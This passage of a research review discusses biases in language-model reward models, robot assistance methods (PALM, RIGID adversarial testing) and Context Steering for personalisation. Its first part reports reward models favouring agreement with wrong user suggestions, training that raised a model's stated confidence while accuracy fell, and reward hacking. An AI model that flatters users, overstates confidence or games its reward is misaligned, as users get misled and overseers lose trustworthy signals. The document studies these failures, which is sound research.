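Developers use the same approach to train language models. People choose between answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Here, the features that happen to coincide with those choices include length, a confident tone and agreement with the user.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the one that led a widely used accuracy benchmark. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one by 22.6% on average. The paper also added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that each model had got right, and the models then favoured agreeing with the user in 24% to 63% of cases.

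Some attempts to fix such biases overcorrected. An older model was biased towards long answers. Several newer models were trained on data meant to remove that bias, and they sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Fein and colleagues reduced the biases about length and uncertainty by removing a single direction from the model's internal representation. This method didn't work for the bias towards agreeing with the user, because it also reduced agreement when the user was right.

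Fixing one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) added a length penalty while training a small language model. The average answer shortened from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty caused neither change.

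Lamparth and colleagues also proved that no score calculated on a fixed set of test answers can always distinguish a real fix from one that moves the problem to another feature, even if the score uses the true reward. The evaluation has to include answers the model gives after optimisation. They surveyed 30 published correction methods and found none with enough reported evidence to make the distinction.

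Accuracy benchmarks are still useful when optimisation is mild. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), accuracy correlated at 0.87 with results when 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 ready-made answers. Accuracy predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well, and some of the most accurate reward models didn't improve a language model built from a different starting point than their own. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) also found that reward models tended to cause reward hacking if they were accurate on other models' answers but not on those of the model in training.

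Collecting more of the same preferences won't remove these biases. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) builds on a proof that, for a simplified class of models, reliance on spurious features can persist even with unlimited data from the same source. It adds ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in a spurious feature such as length, with the winner chosen at random. Like a comparison involving a spoon behind the head, a tie supplies evidence that the original data lacked. But someone has to suspect that a feature is spurious before they can construct ties for it.

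## Adapting to unfamiliar people and testing for failures

PALM trains a robot to work out what an unfamiliar person needs from how they move, and RIGID searches for movements that would make a trained robot fail.

### A shared reward with hidden details

Both methods model assistance as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), in which the person and the robot share a reward but only the person knows where the itch is. At each step both take an action, and they receive the reward R(state, robot's action, person's action). The robot observes its own joint angles, the positions of the person's joints and any contact forces, while the person observes their own joint angles and the tip of the robot's arm.

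To create a simulated person for the robot to practise with, He and colleagues train one alongside a robot on the shared reward, giving both the itch location. They then keep the simulated person and train a new robot that isn't given the location, using the old robot as an expert for it to imitate.

To get a varied population, they change the location of the itch and add a penalty for effort. With a higher penalty, the simulated person moves more steadily and is more likely to expose the itchy spot to the robot than to try scratching it themselves.

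### How PALM infers what a person needs

PALM stands for Prediction-based Assistive Latent eMbedding. It works as follows:

1. An encoder, which is a recurrent neural network, reads the last four time steps of the interaction and compresses them into z, a list of four numbers.
2. The robot's policy chooses an action based on z and the current observation.
3. A decoder, another neural network, predicts the person's next action from z.
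4. Training adjusts all three networks together, so that both the predictions and the robot's behaviour improve.

An action here is a change in the person's pose, which a robot can track from outside. The encoder and decoder train on this loss:

L = ‖D(z) − a‖² + c × KL(E(z; τ) ‖ N(z))

D(z) is the decoder's prediction and a is what the person did next, so the first term is the squared prediction error. In the second term, τ is the recent interaction, E(z; τ) is the distribution of z that the encoder produces from it, and N(z) is a normal distribution. The KL divergence penalises the difference between these two distributions, which encourages the encoder to place similar people close together. The constant c sets the strength of the penalty.

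With a new user, the robot first collects 2,500 time steps of interaction, which He and colleagues put at 150 seconds. It then makes one to five small updates to reduce the same loss. This requires no reward labels, because the person's next action is the correct answer.

He and colleagues compared PALM with methods that learn z in other ways. RMA, a method for four-legged robots, gives the policy facts about its environment, such as friction, and then trains a network to estimate them from experience. The equivalent facts about a person aren't obvious, so the researchers tried the coordinates of the itch, and also an arbitrary label for each simulated person. Two other methods, LILI and RILI, train z to predict rewards.

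A simple reaching task shows the difference. A robot arm has to move a simulated person, represented by a point, to a hidden target on a circle. When the robot makes contact, the person pushes at right angles to the target's direction, so the push reveals where the target is. The 36 training people have targets in three quarters of the circle, and the 12 test people have theirs in the remaining quarter. A good encoder should arrange the people in a ring, with the test people filling the gap.

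Only PALM recovered the ring. He and colleagues suggest that hand-made identifiers carry no information about how a person behaves, so RMA arranged them in ways that didn't extend to new people. Rewards are ambiguous, since a low reward could occur with many different people. The robot also can't adapt to a new user by predicting rewards, because it receives none from that user.

### Results on held-out simulated people

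For the scratching task, the researchers divided the arm into four parts and held out the itches in one of them. The scores below are for held-out people and are expressed as a fraction of the reward earned by a robot that knows the hidden information.

| Task | Plain recurrent network | PALM without the prediction loss | PALM | PALM after adapting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
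| Scratching, itches along a line | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Scratching, itches anywhere | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Scratching, itches anywhere and three effort penalties | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

PALM did better than the plain network every time, although the reaching scores varied by about 0.1 across only three random seeds. Even after adapting, PALM earned about half of what an informed robot would, or less.

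The prediction loss made a clear difference in reaching but not in scratching. With itches along a line, PALM scored slightly higher without it, so most of PALM's advantage over the plain network in that test must come from something else. The reason may be that PALM's policy received the current observation directly, alongside z, while the plain network's policy did not. The prediction loss still makes adaptation possible, but adaptation added only 0.01 to 0.05.

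PALM's lead was smaller in a third task, washing a patch of skin on the forearm. He and colleagues think this is because a robot can succeed just by keeping contact with the forearm, if the simulated person learns to turn their arm to help.

These tests cover a narrow kind of unfamiliarity. The held-out people had itches or targets in new places, but they were generated by the same procedure as the training people. He and colleagues say that PALM works best with people close to the training population. They expect it to fail with someone who acts adversarially, because it has no safe behaviour to fall back on.

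### Searching for natural movements that cause failures

One way to test a robot is to train a simulated person to make it fail. In the itch-scratching task, that person learns to hide their arm where the robot can't reach it. He and colleagues consider this failure acceptable because ordinary users are unlikely to do the same. They are much more concerned when a small jerk of the arm sends the robot flailing and spinning. RIGID looks for failures like this second one. Like Assisted Reward Design, it looks for problems before release, but it varies the person instead of the road and searches for failures directly.

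RIGID trains an adversary, a simulated person who maximises:

score = −R − λ × U

R is the robot's reward, U measures how unnatural the adversary's movements are, and λ sets how much naturalness matters. To estimate U, RIGID trains a discriminator, a neural network that learns to distinguish the adversary's movements from those of the original simulated person. Its target output is −1 for the original movements and +1 for the adversary's, and U is the average of the squared output over the adversary's movements. U is 0 if the two sets are identical, because the best possible output is then 0, and 1 if they are completely distinguishable. RIGID alternates between training the adversary and the discriminator, so the discriminator adapts as the adversary changes.

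The numbers in this example are invented:

| Person's movement | R | U | Score with λ = 0 | Score with λ = 1 | Score with λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual movement | 1.0 | 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Small jerk | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −2.2 |
| Hiding the arm | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 | −9.0 |

The adversary hides the arm when λ is 0, jerks it when λ is 1, and moves as usual when λ is 10. The behaviour changes abruptly at λ ≈ 0.29 and λ = 4. He and colleagues found similar jumps in their experiments. RIGID therefore starts with widely spaced values of λ and then tries more values where naturalness changed the most. A full search takes 54 training runs and 648 hours of processor-core time.

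Each run produces one point on a chart. The horizontal axis shows naturalness, the proportion of the adversary's movements that the discriminator classifies as the original person's. The vertical axis shows how badly the robot did, from 0 to 1. The outermost points form the natural-adversarial frontier. For any point on it, the search found no other adversary that was both more natural and more harmful.

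If a robot fails only when people move very strangely, its frontier drops sharply and has little area under it, so a smaller area means a more robust robot. But a single dangerous movement may not show up in the area, and He and colleagues say the full plot is still needed.

### Tests with people

He and colleagues applied RIGID to two robots that had each trained in the ordinary way, with one simulated person. Such robots almost always succeeded with that person, but RIGID found many failures at naturalness scores between 0.4 and 0.8.

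Eight novices then watched a few successful episodes and used the robots in virtual reality, moving in a similar way. One of the authors also tried to cause collisions with the robot, to imitate a wider range of users over a longer period. All the results, including the author's, fell below RIGID's frontier, meaning that RIGID had found movements that were equally natural but worse for the robot. The author also found the robot with the larger area easier to break, because just extending an arm could set it rotating out of control.

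This is reasonable evidence that RIGID finds failures that people miss. He and colleagues also take it as support for the frontier being exhaustive, meaning that it encloses every possible failure, but nine people are too few to establish that. An experiment in their appendix suggests the frontier is not exhaustive, because a different measure of naturalness led to failures that the original search had missed. They also say that RIGID's measure of robustness predicts performance with real users, but the comparison behind this claim consists of two robots and one author's impression.

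Another 15 novices judged whether the naturalness scores made sense. They compared RIGID's movements with those of real users that had similar scores, and chose which was closer to the original simulated person's. They found no large difference, as the scores implied. However, they compared still images. The researchers acknowledge that the discriminator can't assess how a movement unfolds over time either, because it has no memory. Both checks could therefore miss a sequence of ordinary poses with odd timing.

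### Comparing ways to train the robot

He and colleagues used RIGID to compare four training methods:

| Training method | Area under the frontier (lower is more robust) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with one simulated person | 0.630 | 1.00 |
| Population training with three simulated people | 0.584 | 0.83 |
| PALM | 0.668 | 0.95 |
| Retraining on RIGID's failures | 0.473 | 1.00 |

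They write that existing robustness methods do better than ordinary training on this measure. Their figures support this for population training, which also had the lowest success rate, but PALM did worse than ordinary training on both measures. The difference in area may be noise, because the paper gives no margin of error and its two ordinarily trained robots, which differed only in random seed, also had different areas. PALM also trained on itches anywhere on the arm, while the RIGID version of the task used two fixed spots. Either way, PALM had better results with held-out people but was not more robust here.

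For the last method, the researchers picked the adversaries that had harmed the robot most at naturalness scores between 0.2 and 0.8. They then continued training the ordinary robot, with these adversaries as 15% of its partners. This produced the lowest area without reducing the success rate. But RIGID supplied the extra training data and also produced the score, so the result may partly reflect practice on the kinds of failure it tends to find. An independent test would have been more convincing, but the virtual-reality tests used only the two ordinarily trained robots.

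### The dependence on simulated people

In these experiments, movement counts as natural if it resembles 40 recordings of a simulated person, about ten minutes in total. The discriminator might class the movements of someone with a tremor as unnatural, and RIGID would then give too little weight to failures that those movements would cause every day. He and colleagues note that recordings of real people could replace the simulated ones. They make a similar point about PALM, and call realistic variation in human movement an unsolved problem in robotics.

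Later work has started to use real data. *GRACE* (2025) predicts how far a person can move their arms from the scores that occupational therapists already record. The researchers trained it on data from users with diverse mobility and tested it on people they had left out of training. *Learning to Assist* (2026) trains simulated caregivers on interactions between two people, then tests them on simulated recipients with physical limits absent from training. Faster simulation is also making broader testing more practical. *Assistax* (2025), a benchmark that evaluates robots with unfamiliar simulated people, runs up to 412 times faster than Assistive Gym, the simulator used for PALM and RIGID.

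Another option is to constrain the adversary without recordings. Adversaries in cooperative tasks tend to sabotage their own side. To address this, Lauffer, Shah and Carroll (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, require the adversary to be rational, meaning that its behaviour must be the best response to some possible partner. This would presumably rule out someone who hides an itchy arm from every helper. It might also rule out muscle spasms, which serve no purpose with any partner but are a realistic risk for the people these robots are meant to help.

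### Adjusting how far a language model personalises its answers

Context Steering controls how much a user's statement about themselves, such as "I am a toddler", affects the answer. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and give every possible next token a score that determines its probability. Context Steering calculates these scores twice, with and without the user's statement, and combines them:

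new score = score with context + λ × (score with context − score without context)

This λ is unrelated to the one in RIGID. At λ = −1 the context has no effect. At λ = 0 the model responds as it normally would to a prompt that includes the context, and higher values exaggerate the difference the context makes.

Suppose a model is explaining Newton's second law to a toddler and has only two possible next words, "push" and "force". In this invented example, "push" scores 2 and "force" scores 1 with the context, while "push" scores 0 and "force" scores 2 without it. The probability of "push" is then 12% at λ = −1, 73% at λ = 0 and 98% at λ = 1.

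He and colleagues tested the method by asking a small Llama 2 model about films and giving it a favourite genre that didn't fit the film, such as comedy for *Blade Runner 2049*. They varied λ from −1 to 3. Fifteen participants, who didn't know its value, each rated 70 answers for personalisation. Ratings rose with λ (Spearman's ρ = 0.67, p < 0.001), but they didn't measure usefulness or accuracy. At λ = 3, one answer described Jared Leto's performance as comic relief.

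Accuracy on a set of science questions fell by at most 4.6% at λ = 3, but λ values of 4 and above usually caused numerical problems. The method needs no extra training, but it roughly doubles the computation. He and his colleagues expect the context to have less effect in long inputs, and they don't know how to make different pieces of context guide different parts of an answer.

They also ran the formula in reverse, to estimate which unstated belief most likely produced a given text. On tweets with implied hateful messages about Black people, this method identified the intended message 82% of the time, compared with 50% for a language model asked directly and 88% for people. On tweets about Muslims, it did slightly worse than the language model (60.5% against 62%).

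*PrefReward* (2026) builds an explicit model of each user's preferences from their history. It criticises Context Steering for lacking such a model and for relying on "shallow contextual similarity". The first criticism is accurate, and it matters when what users say about themselves is a poor guide to what they want. For example, a physics professor might want a simple explanation to use with a child, but raising λ would make the answer more academic.
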